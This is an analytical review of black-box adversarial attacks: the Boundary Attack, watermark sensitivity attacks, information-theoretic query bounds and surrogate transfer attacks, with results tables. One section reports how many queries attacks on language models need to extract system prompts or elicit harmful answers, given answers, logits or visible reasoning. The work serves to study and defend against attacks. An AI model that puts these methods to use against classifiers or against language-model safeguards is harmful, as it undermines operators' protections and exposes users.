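The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs no scores. Unlike most attacks, it starts with a picture that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph while keeping it misclassified. Random noise usually serves as the starting point, because the classifier gives it a different label from the photograph's. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can start from any picture with that label.

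Each round has two moves:

1. The attacker takes a short random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and submits the result. If the target now classifies the picture correctly, the attacker undoes the step.
2. Otherwise, the attacker moves the picture slightly closer to the original and submits it again. The attacker keeps this move only if the target still misclassifies the picture.

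The boundary separates the inputs that the target classifies correctly from those that it doesn't. Up close, a smooth boundary looks flat, and from a point on a flat boundary about half of all sideways steps stay on the misclassified side. The attack uses this to set its step size. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps stay misclassified, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way and stops when they have shrunk to almost nothing.

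Part of the direction in this attack comes from the original photograph, which the attacker already has. The attacker therefore knows its direction and distance without a query. In the terms of premise 3, the target's one-bit replies guide the search, but only by showing where the boundary blocks the path to the original. Sideways steps then let the attacker slide along the boundary to places closer to the original.

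Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with white-box methods on ResNet-50. The changes below are medians of the squared change per colour value over 250 pictures, and the counts of forward and backward passes are averages over 20 pictures. A forward pass runs the network once on one input, which is one query for a black-box attacker. A backward pass computes a gradient and requires white-box access.

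| Attack | Access | Squared change | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | White-box | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 | 37 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |

An attacker who received only labels found changes about as small as those found by attackers who knew every parameter, but needed about 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool and nearly 40 times as many as the Carlini and Wagner attack. The starting point mattered little, since ten runs on the same picture ended at essentially two different changes of similar size.

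The 1.2 million queries are for running the attack until it stops improving. An attacker who only wants a change that people don't notice can stop much earlier. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture was clearly a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

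Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. For a few pictures, the final changes were as small as on the ImageNet networks. For most, they were at least a thousand times larger in squared size and sometimes left slightly visible noise, though most of the altered pictures were still close to indistinguishable from the originals. The experiment shows that the attack can work on a deployed system, but it covered too few pictures per model to give a success rate.

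### The precedent of watermark detectors

Attackers used yes-or-no replies in this way against digital watermarks long before anyone used them against neural networks. A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in a picture or recording to identify illegal copies. In a simple scheme, the publisher adds a secret noise pattern to the pixels, and a detector checks for the mark by measuring how strongly a picture correlates with that pattern. If the attacker can run the detector, perhaps because it is built into a media player, every test of a modified picture is a query with label-only feedback. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) studied how an attacker can exploit such tests in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*.

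*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes the general method. The attacker first finds a picture on the detector's boundary, for instance by turning pixels grey until the watermark is no longer detectable. This picture can be ugly, because it is only a starting point for measurements. From there, the attacker changes one pixel at a time and uses binary search to find how large a change flips the verdict. A pixel with twice the weight in the secret pattern flips it after half the change, so the attacker can calculate the weights from the sizes of the changes.

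If the detector adds up weighted pixel values, the number of boundary points needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and a picture of 128 by 128 has 16,384 pixels. An attacker who has recovered the pattern can subtract it from the marked picture or add it to other pictures to forge the mark. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear spam filters with continuous features uses the same kind of search to measure the filter's weights.

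Later attacks did not assume a linear detector. Quiring and colleagues describe the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which performs gradient descent using only yes-or-no replies. It is certain to find the smallest change if the boundary is convex, and its designers also reported good results on other boundaries. In the first BOWS contest, entrants tried to remove a watermark with as little damage to the pictures as possible, and Westfeld (2006) succeeded with a specialised sensitivity attack.

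Quiring and colleagues show that attacks on watermark detectors and attacks on classifiers solve the same problem, which is to find the smallest change that moves an input across a boundary. The two research communities worked for years without noticing the overlap, yet they arrived at similar search rules. This is good evidence for premise 3, since a simple watermark detector is a fixed formula with none of the peculiarities of a trained neural network. The evidence is strongest for linear detectors, the easiest case.

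### How literally to take the word "gradient"

Researchers often say that a black-box attacker recovers the target's gradient from its replies, and for some attacks this is literally true. The formula of Ilyas and colleagues estimates the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute, and the estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of directions grows and the shifts shrink. For a linear watermark detector, the secret pattern is the gradient of the correlation score, so an attacker can recover that gradient from yes-or-no replies alone. The level of detail in the replies therefore doesn't determine whether an attack recovers a gradient.

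The Boundary Attack and the Square Attack compare pictures that lie some distance apart and keep the better one, or the one that is still misclassified, without computing a slope at any point. Here "gradient" means only that some changes help, that the replies show which ones, and that the helpful changes add up.

The two meanings differ when a defence masks the gradient, making the slope useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A well-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its output probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, where small changes to the input barely move them. The gradients that attackers follow then nearly vanish. Brendel and colleagues recount that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on such networks first fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to almost 100% when attackers used the network's raw scores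 instead of the probabilities computed from them.

The Boundary Attack, which uses only the target's labels, can succeed on networks where a simple gradient-based attack fails. Brendel and colleagues tested it on two distilled networks, both of which defeated a white-box method that takes one step along the gradient. On handwritten digits, the Boundary Attack found changes with a median squared size of 0.0042, compared with 0.0036 for the same network without distillation. On small photographs, distillation roughly doubled the squared size, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the changes were still tiny. Brendel and colleagues expect attacks that estimate gradients from scores to be vulnerable too, because random elements in the network or a flat plateau around each picture can spoil the estimate.

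*Square Attack* likewise reports that its random search sometimes does better than white-box attacks on networks with masked gradients. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applied random search to attacks that may alter only a few pixels, but by any amount, and it outperformed every white-box attack in the paper's comparison. A likely reason is that random search directly measures the effect of replacing a pixel, while a gradient describes the effect of changing it slightly.

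Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query attacks in *BlackboxBench*, some score-based and some label-only, and found that all fit the same loop. The attacker chooses a starting picture, queries the target, generates a change and decides whether to accept it, then repeats the last three steps. The attacks that performed best in their tests use more sophisticated methods to generate changes than the Square Attack or the Boundary Attack. When the target returns scores, the most efficient attacks also use surrogate models.

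Premise 3 holds for the image classifiers and watermark detectors in these experiments because it requires only a mechanical rule that turns replies into a direction. It would fail in several cases if "direction" had to mean the slope at the current input. An operator who flattens the slope stops the attacks that depend on measuring it. The other attacks need only a reliable comparison between one altered picture and the next, and a classifier that answers its customers consistently also gives attackers that comparison.

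## How many queries an attack needs

A lower bound on the number of queries holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. Such bounds can be derived from information theory by comparing how much information the attacker needs with how much each reply can provide.

Suppose that the attacker wants one of K equally likely candidates, that each reply takes one of b possible values, and that the attacker accepts a probability ε of ending up with the wrong candidate. The number of queries N must then satisfy

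N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / log₂ b

Identifying one of K candidates takes log₂ K bits of information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an attacker who errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. A reply with b possible values conveys at most log₂ b bits, whatever the attacker has asked before, so N replies convey at most N log₂ b bits.

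With about a million candidates (K = 2²⁰), a 5% chance of error and yes-or-no replies, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 18 queries. An attacker who can ask whether the right candidate belongs to any chosen set needs 20, each of which halves the remaining candidates. Nineteen are not enough, because 19 yes-or-no replies can come out in only 2¹⁹ ways, so the attacker can identify at most half of the candidates. Fano's bound is slightly too low here, but it also applies when replies are sometimes wrong.

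The same bound appears in research on group testing, where a tester looks for a few defective items by testing items in pools. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) derives it for yes-or-no tests that give the wrong result with probability q. Each test then provides at most 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten defective items out of 1,000, so a tester who accepts a 5% chance of identifying the wrong ten needs at least 73 error-free tests. Testing the items one at a time could take nearly 1,000 tests. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) proves that the same lower bound holds when the tester chooses each pool based on earlier results.

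The bound depends on how much information a query can get from the target, which is at most the number of bits the reply could hold. On a combination lock without a display, each reply reveals only whether the setting just tried is correct. If there are 2²⁰ settings, the reply is almost certain to be "no" and conveys about 0.00002 bits on average. The table shows how this affects the bound for K = 2²⁰ and ε = 0.05.

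| Replies | Most information per reply | Lower bound on queries |
|---|---|---|
| One of a million values, all informative | 20 bits | 1 |
| Yes or no, about any set of candidates | 1 bit | 18 |
| The same, but 11% of replies are wrong | 0.5 bits | 36 |
| Yes or no, about one candidate at a time | 0.00002 bits | about 880,000 |

In the last case, a searcher who never repeats a candidate actually needs about 996,000 tries, or 95% of the total.

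### When the training set is the only secret

Attackers rarely need to find one particular adversarial example, because a photograph usually has many nearby and any of them will work. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a bound that accounts for this. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale, with positions in between defined by the number of queries.

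Głuch and Urbanke consider a target that sorts inputs into two classes and returns only the label. The attacker makes queries and then commits to a rule that changes every possible input by a distance of at most ρ. The rule's success is the share of ordinary inputs that it turns into errors. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which an attacker can reach at least half the maximum share possible with white-box access, with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of training data.

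This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training set and any random choices the algorithm made. If the algorithm made no random choices, an attacker who also had the training set could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries. Real attackers know less, so any lower bound on the number of queries this attacker needs also holds for them.

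The definition follows the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker stops querying before preparing the adversarial examples. It fits the pixel program less well, because that program queries the target about the picture it is altering. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the number of queries needed for a single input is a separate question. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines query complexity as a function of the number of inputs under attack, and requires the attacker to find an adversarial example for every input that has one.

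Głuch and Urbanke's main theorem states that

N ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

Here κ is the probability of failure the attacker accepts, and s is the best chance of success without any queries. Precisely, s is the largest probability, over random training sets, that a single rule fixed in advance reaches half of the white-box maximum.

A counting argument gives the same result. N label-only replies have at most 2ᴺ possible combinations, so the attacker chooses among at most 2ᴺ rules. Each rule succeeds against at most a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced. Together, the rules cover at most a share 2ᴺ · s, which must be at least 1 − κ. Głuch and Urbanke derive the bound using entropy. Their rule of thumb is that a learning algorithm is harder to attack when its decision boundaries have more entropy. The entropy is high if different training sets lead to very different boundaries.

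Each label-only query can therefore at most double the attacker's chance of success. If the best prepared rule works against one classifier in a million, the theorem guarantees that an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs at least 20 queries. If the rule works against half of them, the theorem guarantees only one query. It guarantees 1,000 queries only if no prepared rule works against more than about one classifier in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it gives strong protection only where transfer attacks almost never work.

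Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest training example, can meet this condition. Głuch and Urbanke place the two classes on parallel line segments and draw about m training examples from each. A point in a long gap between examples on one segment may be closest to an example on the other, and the classifier then mislabels it. An attacker who finds the gaps in one stretch learns almost nothing about the gaps elsewhere, so the attacker has to explore the whole length. The number of queries therefore grows at least in proportion to m. For this result, the share of the white-box maximum that the attack must reach depends on the distance between the segments and may be close to the whole maximum, rather than being fixed at half.

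A classifier that separates the segments with a straight line should be much easier to attack. Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attacker can approximately recover the line by finding two of its points with binary search, and that the number of queries needed doesn't depend on m. The nearest-neighbour classifier may not protect a single input much better, because its labels around any point depend only on nearby examples. An attacker interested in one input should therefore need only queries near it.

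The paper's second case is quadratic networks, which square the values in their hidden layer. The two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions, and the network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, a quadratic network in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of length 0.18 were enough to cause errors on about half of the inputs.

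Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attack on these networks needs on the order of d queries. They prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors fill a single, randomly oriented cap of the sphere and the attacker again has to come close to the white-box maximum. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect that an attack using on the order of d² queries exists.

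Another of their theorems ties the guarantee to accuracy. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs and a white-box attacker can cause errors on a share η, the attacker needs at least

log₂(η / 3Cδ)

queries. C measures how much likelier an error can be at a slightly altered input than on ordinary data. The guarantee grows slowly even in the favourable case of C = 1. A classifier with a 1% error rate gets at most six queries, and the network with an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ gets 64.

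Głuch and Urbanke also describe a universal defence, which wraps any two-class classifier in a randomised procedure. It at most doubles the error rate and forces the attacker to make a number of queries of order

Δ / (√d · ρ)

where Δ is the distance between the classes. The added randomness gives the decision boundary more entropy, and the attacker has to learn about it through queries. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. Ignoring constant factors, a guarantee of 1,000 queries would cover only changes shorter than 1/388,000 of the distance between the classes.

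### Measurements on language models

Language models reply with text, which can convey far more than a label. Some services also return logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), or show the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on which of these the attacker can see.

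In one study, researchers tested attacks on seven models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4). The attacks tried to extract the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. Attacks that saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Access to logits reduced this to about a hundred, and access to the model's visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

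Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated the leakage, the number of bits each reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds. They plotted the number of queries against the leakage on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. For attacks that didn't use the replies to choose their queries, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Making the models choose their words less randomly lowered the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, again with a slope near −1.

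The flat slopes of the fixed attacks come partly from the experiment's design, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that feedback determines how many queries an attack needs. Kaneko and Baldwin note that these attacks ignore the logits, so revealing logits can raise the estimated leakage without changing the number of queries. They also stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, which limits how far the counts can rise when little information leaks.

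The adaptive and fixed attacks also differ in ways other than feedback. The fixed attack has the target model paraphrase prepared requests, then submits the paraphrases. One adaptive attack uses a second language model to write new requests in response to refusals, so it has the help of a capable model as well as the target's replies. The other, greedy coordinate gradient, adds text to the request and optimises it token by token. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment would have to run the same attack with real replies and with irrelevant ones.

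Greedy coordinate gradient normally needs white-box access because it uses the target's gradients. Kaneko and Baldwin replaced the gradients with token probabilities, which they took from the target's logits or estimated from sampled replies. In their description, each step compares every token in the vocabulary, which usually contains at least tens of thousands of tokens. If every comparison counted as a query, the first step would exhaust the 2,000-query limit. The reported counts must therefore leave out most of these comparisons, so they may understate the number of calls to the target.

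The leakage estimates have another problem. In the harmful-answer task, an automated moderation service judges success from the text of the answer alone, so logits and reasoning cannot add information about whether an attempt succeeded. Any increase in the estimated leakage must have another cause. The estimator, a small language model, may predict success more easily from the longer input, or successes may have been more common in the runs that revealed logits or reasoning.

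Higher success rates alone could produce much of the observed relation. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, learning whether a given attempt succeeded conveys 0.011 bits on average, and the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If one in 30 succeeds, the figures are 0.21 bits and 30 attempts. The slope between these two points on log-log axes is about −1.2, even though the attempts are independent and make no use of feedback.

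The estimation method also gives only a lower bound on the leakage. Because the required number of queries is calculated by dividing by the leakage, an underestimate makes defenders think an attack needs more queries than it does. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own university, describes the estimates as conservative but still approximations. An operator who wants a safe query limit would need an upper bound on the leakage.

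### Errors in the proposed formula

Kaneko and Baldwin explain the slope of −1 with a theorem. Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, and let Iₘₐₓ be the largest number of bits that any single query can reveal about T. The theorem states that every attack, adaptive or not, needs

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / Iₘₐₓ

queries to bring the probability of error down to ε. *Spore* (2026) uses the formula as given to analyse attacks that extract private information from language models.

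The formula fails in a simple case. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the target reports it truthfully when queried. One query reveals T with no chance of error, but because Iₘₐₓ is 1 bit, the theorem implies at least seven queries for an error of 1% and ten for an error of 0.1%. An attacker who accepts an error of 50% can guess without making any queries, yet the theorem implies at least one.

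The proof misuses Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the inequality requires the attacker to receive at least 1 − H(ε) bits, which is never more than one. H(ε) is the uncertainty the attacker may still have at the end. The proof replaces H(ε) with the larger quantity log₂(1/ε) and then treats that quantity as information the attacker must acquire.

The theorem is still wrong when replies are noisy, though by less. Suppose the target answers the yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each query. Each reply then conveys 0.029 bits, so the theorem implies that an attacker needs at least 229 queries for an error rate of 1%. But a majority vote over about 135 replies achieves that rate, and an attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads by 12 needs about 60 queries on average.

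Another step in the proof holds only if a reply never reveals more than Iₘₐₓ bits on average, even after earlier replies. But an early reply can make later ones more informative. For example, a system might give callers their 10-bit account number on request and return a 1,000-bit secret to anyone who submits the right number. At first, asking for the number reveals 10 bits, while guessing it reveals about 1 bit on average, because only one guess in 1,024 is right. Iₘₐₓ is therefore 10 bits, which would limit two queries to 20 bits, but a caller who asks for the number and then submits it learns all 1,010 bits.

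The problem doesn't affect the bound at the start of this section, because a reply with b possible values can never convey more than log₂ b bits, whatever came before. It also doesn't affect the figure of 880,000 for a search that tests one candidate at a time. As the searcher rules out candidates, the next reply becomes more informative if the search is still going on, but the search is also more likely to have ended already, which more than offsets the gain.

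For a secret with K possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a sound lower bound on the number of queries, with (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 in the numerator, assuming that replies are independent once the secret is fixed. They then simplify the numerator to log₂(1/ε) for large K. The simplified bound still holds under that assumption but is much weaker. For K = 2²⁰, ε = 0.05 and one bit per reply, it gives 5 queries instead of 18. It also no longer depends on the secret's length. A system prompt with twice as many random characters takes about twice as many bits to identify, but the simplified bound stays the same.

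Kaneko and Baldwin also state that the number of queries needed for a permitted failure rate ε drops suddenly, from about 1/ε when almost nothing leaks to about log(1/ε) once a small, fixed amount leaks. Random sampling is a counterexample for attacks that need only one success. With a 1 in 50 chance of success per attempt, 228 attempts reduce the chance of total failure to 1%, and 456 reduce it to 0.01%, so the number of attempts already grows with log(1/ε).

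### Finding an answer and confirming it

When replies are noisy, the number needed to become confident in an answer grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed probability of error. For a choice between two possibilities, *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives this number, up to constant factors, as log(1/ε) divided by the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently the target replies in the two cases. The rule applies provided that no single reply comes close to settling the question.

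If the two possibilities are equally likely, the squared Hellinger distance and the information per reply also differ by at most a constant factor. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude here, though not a strict minimum. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) derives a more general rule for unequal starting probabilities and for cases where one kind of error matters more than the other.

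With many possibilities, the attacker must first find a likely answer and then confirm it. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) describes a strategy whose expected number of queries is at most roughly the sum of two terms:

(initial uncertainty / information per query) + (log(1/ε) / strength of confirming evidence per query)

The first term grows with the size of the secret and falls as replies become more informative. The second term grows with the required confidence, and its denominator measures how well the best queries distinguish the leading answer from the others. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula combines the second term's numerator with the first term's denominator.

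Adapting queries to earlier replies can reduce how many either stage needs. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) compares adaptive strategies with fixed ones for problems where the tester knows all the possible answers and how likely each reply is under each of them. For both, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, and only the multiplier differs. Someone attacking a language model doesn't know the possible answers or the reply probabilities, so the result doesn't predict the size of the gap between Kaneko and Baldwin's two groups of attacks.

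The tasks in their experiments also differ in how much confirmation they need. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can often recognise one on sight. An attacker who extracts a system prompt may need further queries to check whether the model invented it.

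## Attacks that send no queries to the target

A lower bound on queries protects a target only against attackers who must learn about it from its replies. An attacker who prepares a transfer attack on a surrogate model may not need any replies.

Against an image classifier, the surrogate is usually a public network trained on similar photographs. The attacker then works as follows:

1. Take a photograph x with the correct label y.
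2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss, a number that rises as the surrogate becomes less confident in y.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a value is now further than ρ from its original, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times or more, and send the result to the target.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

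xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y))

where L is the surrogate's loss and "clip" stands for step 4. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and lowers the loss for that label instead.

Until the final submission, this is an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate, and it nearly always fools the surrogate within a few rounds. The target may still classify the picture correctly, because some of the changes exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. Much of the research on transfer attacks is therefore about finding changes that would mislead many networks. Suya and colleagues describe several approaches, including averaging the gradient over successive steps, randomly resizing and shifting the picture before computing the gradient, attacking the surrogate's internal features instead of its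 final output, and attacking several surrogates at once. Researchers use similar methods to stop a network from memorising its training examples.

### What a surrogate is worth in queries

A surrogate's gradient and an estimate made from the target's replies do the same job, so it is possible to compare them. With n random directions, at two queries each, the estimate's cosine with the target's gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where d is the number of colour values. If the surrogate's gradient has cosine c with the target's, the number of queries that would buy an equally good direction is

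N = 2d · c² / (1 − c²)

The table gives the result for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528), again assuming that the target's gradient is the same everywhere. The last column compares the Euclidean length of the change with that of the shortest change a white-box attacker could use.

| Cosine between the two gradients | Queries for an equally good direction | Length of the change needed |
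|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 750 | 20 times the shortest |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 2 times |

Even a poor surrogate can therefore replace thousands of queries. But an attacker who sends queries can improve the direction by sending more of them, because the errors of independent estimates partly cancel. The surrogate's error is the same at every step and doesn't cancel, so more computation on the surrogate doesn't improve the cosine. On this simple model, transfer attacks should do well when the permitted change is many times larger than the smallest change that would work, and badly when it is only slightly larger.

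Measurements on ordinary networks fit the first half of that prediction. According to Suya and colleagues, almost all untargeted transfer attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time when they may change each colour value by up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. With half that limit, success can fall below 60%. In an experiment by Co and colleagues, uniform random noise with the limit of 16 raised a classifier's error rate by less than five percentage points. An attacker who loses access to the target's replies can therefore still use the surrogate to choose a direction instead of sampling blindly.

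### Why different models make the same mistakes

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists about ten theories of why models share errors, several of which describe the same process at different stages.

One account attributes the transfer of attacks between networks to their training data. A classifier learns whatever patterns predict the labels, including faint ones that people don't notice. These non-robust features are real regularities in the photographs, so networks trained on similar photographs tend to rely on them, and a change that disturbs them can mislead all of those networks.

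Another explanation for transfer is that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes a picture over one network's boundary often pushes it over another's. A related theory is that the changes that fool a network fill a connected region with many dimensions, and that the regions of different networks partly overlap. A further explanation is that transfer works best when the networks' gradients point the same way and the loss varies smoothly.

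These accounts are compatible, since the data shape the features and the features shape the boundaries and gradients. But the accounts are broader than the evidence for them. Djilani and colleagues point out that most of the original experiments used undefended targets or large changes, and that the evidence for gradient similarity came from handwritten digits.

Attacks may transfer partly because networks with similar architectures make the same mistakes, but architecture doesn't seem to explain all of it. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 networks from four families, using each as a surrogate for every other. Attacks transferred considerably within every family, but the pattern between families was irregular. Transfer was high between ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, and Swin, a family of Transformers, even though the two process pictures by different mechanisms. In tests by Djilani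 and colleagues, the ordinary surrogate and one of the targets had exactly the same architecture, but the target had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training. No pure transfer attack fooled that target on more than 2.8% of pictures.

Zheng and colleagues propose a better predictor of transfer, Adversarial Divergence. It measures how much the distribution of adversarial changes to the same pictures differs between two networks, and it was low for the pairs with high transfer. This helps an attacker choose a surrogate, but it explains little, because it shows that attacks transfer when both networks are vulnerable to similar changes without showing why they are.

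Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks is more informative about causes, because researchers can change the training while keeping the architecture and the photographs the same. If ordinary networks share errors because they all rely on non-robust features, networks trained to rely less on those features should not share the errors, which is roughly what happens. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 pictures and found that those of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. The result fits the theory about gradients equally well, so it can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

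Suya and colleagues cite a finding that removing the overlap between the surrogate's and the target's training data can make attacks much less successful. They found only one published attack that worked without queries, a ready-made network or any data resembling the target's, and it manipulated the frequencies in the image.

### How much success the attacker loses

Besides their query attacks, Zheng and colleagues tested 30 transfer attacks. The best combination, in untargeted attacks that changed each colour value by at most about 8, succeeded on an average of 78.5% of pictures across 17 targets. Nearly all the attacks that used the target's scores reached a high success rate on ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. These results don't measure how much an attacker's success rate falls without queries, because the targets differ. Three of the 17 targets had undergone adversarial training. If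 those three had resisted every attack, the average over the other 14 would be 95%.

Djilani and colleagues ran both kinds of attack, all untargeted, on the same targets with the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 4. The table shows the results for four adversarially trained targets. The white-box column gives the success of AutoAttack, a standard robustness test, and the query column gives that of the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. The last column gives the best result of any pure transfer attack from an ordinary surrogate.

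| Robust target | White-box access | Queries only | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

Without the target's replies, an attacker with an ordinary surrogate succeeded 80% to 90% less often than the query attack. The query attack found only about a third to two fifths of the errors that a white-box attacker could cause. Adversarial training enlarges the smallest change that works, so an attacker with a tight limit on the size of the change needs a more accurate direction. A fixed surrogate cannot provide one, but more queries can, at least in the simple model above.

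Pure transfer attacks still mostly failed against standard adversarial training when Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 4 to 16. Only three attacks succeeded on more than 20% of the pictures, and all three use the target's replies. The white-box attack had succeeded on 43.8% of the pictures at the limit of 4, so each pure transfer attack at 16 failed on more than half of the pictures on which the white-box attack had succeeded at 4.

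By contrast, the strongest pure transfer attack on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled it on 90.1% of pictures at the limit of 4, using a surrogate from the same broad family. The paper is unclear about the Square Attack's success rate on this network. Its summary of findings gives 79%, but elsewhere the paper attaches that figure to a test with a limit of 16 and twice as many queries. If the summary is right, the transfer attack did better with no queries than the Square Attack did with its full allowance.

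Targeted attacks, which must produce a specific label, are harder to transfer. The surrogate may have the same boundary around the correct label as the target model but different labels on the other side, so an attacker can stop the target from answering "dog" without getting the label they wanted. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) puts the targeted success rate of a well-known 2018 attack at about 20% at best.

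Some reported success rates for targeted transfer attacks are low because the attacks stopped too early. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 well beyond the customary 40 steps. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and another's from about 75% to about 85%. Ilyas and colleagues had succeeded on nearly every picture using queries alone, though on a different network. The gap between transfer and query attacks on an undefended target therefore seems larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, though much smaller than the older figures imply.

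An attacker without queries has no reliable sign of when to stop. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogate kept climbing. Zheng and colleagues also found that several attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next got worse after ten steps. The surrogate's results didn't show whether more steps would help or hurt, but a few replies from the target might have.

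How hard a picture is to attack also depends on different factors for the two kinds of attack. Zheng and colleagues found that query attacks need more queries for pictures far from the target's decision boundary. For transfer attacks, they expect the difference between the surrogate and the target to matter a great deal. An operator cannot judge a picture's risk from transfer attacks by the number of queries a query attack on it would need.

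### Robust networks as surrogates

The attacker in the table above used an ordinary network as the surrogate against a robust target. Robust networks are also publicly available, and Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with robust surrogates. Against Swin-L, this raised the success rate of one pure transfer attack from 0.5% to 8.2%, closing nearly all of the gap to the query-based Square Attack, at 8.7%. Both rates are far below the 26.0% achieved with white-box access.

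Robust surrogates raised success by about 6.4 percentage points on average across the attacks and robust targets, but lowered it by about 35 points against the undefended ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on an ordinary network tends to find weaknesses that other ordinary networks share and that adversarial training removes, while an attack on a robust network has to find weaknesses that survive such training.

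Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) obtained a different result for ordinary targets in *Defense That Attacks*. They prepared untargeted attack images on four small networks, using an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each, and sent the images to larger networks without querying those networks first. Each colour value could change by at most 16. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered photographs, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

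| Surrogates | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Both studies find that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Awad and colleagues also find that they work slightly better against ordinary targets, but Djilani and colleagues find that they work much worse.

The most obvious difference is that the limit on the change was four times larger in the experiment of Awad and colleagues. The surrogates may also have differed in how robust they were. Awad and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, while Djilani and colleagues chose a surrogate from a public ranking of robust networks. Djilani and colleagues say that they studied only extremely robust networks, and they mention earlier work in which mildly robust ones made good surrogates. An experiment that varied the surrogate's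 robustness and the size of the change separately could show how much each matters.

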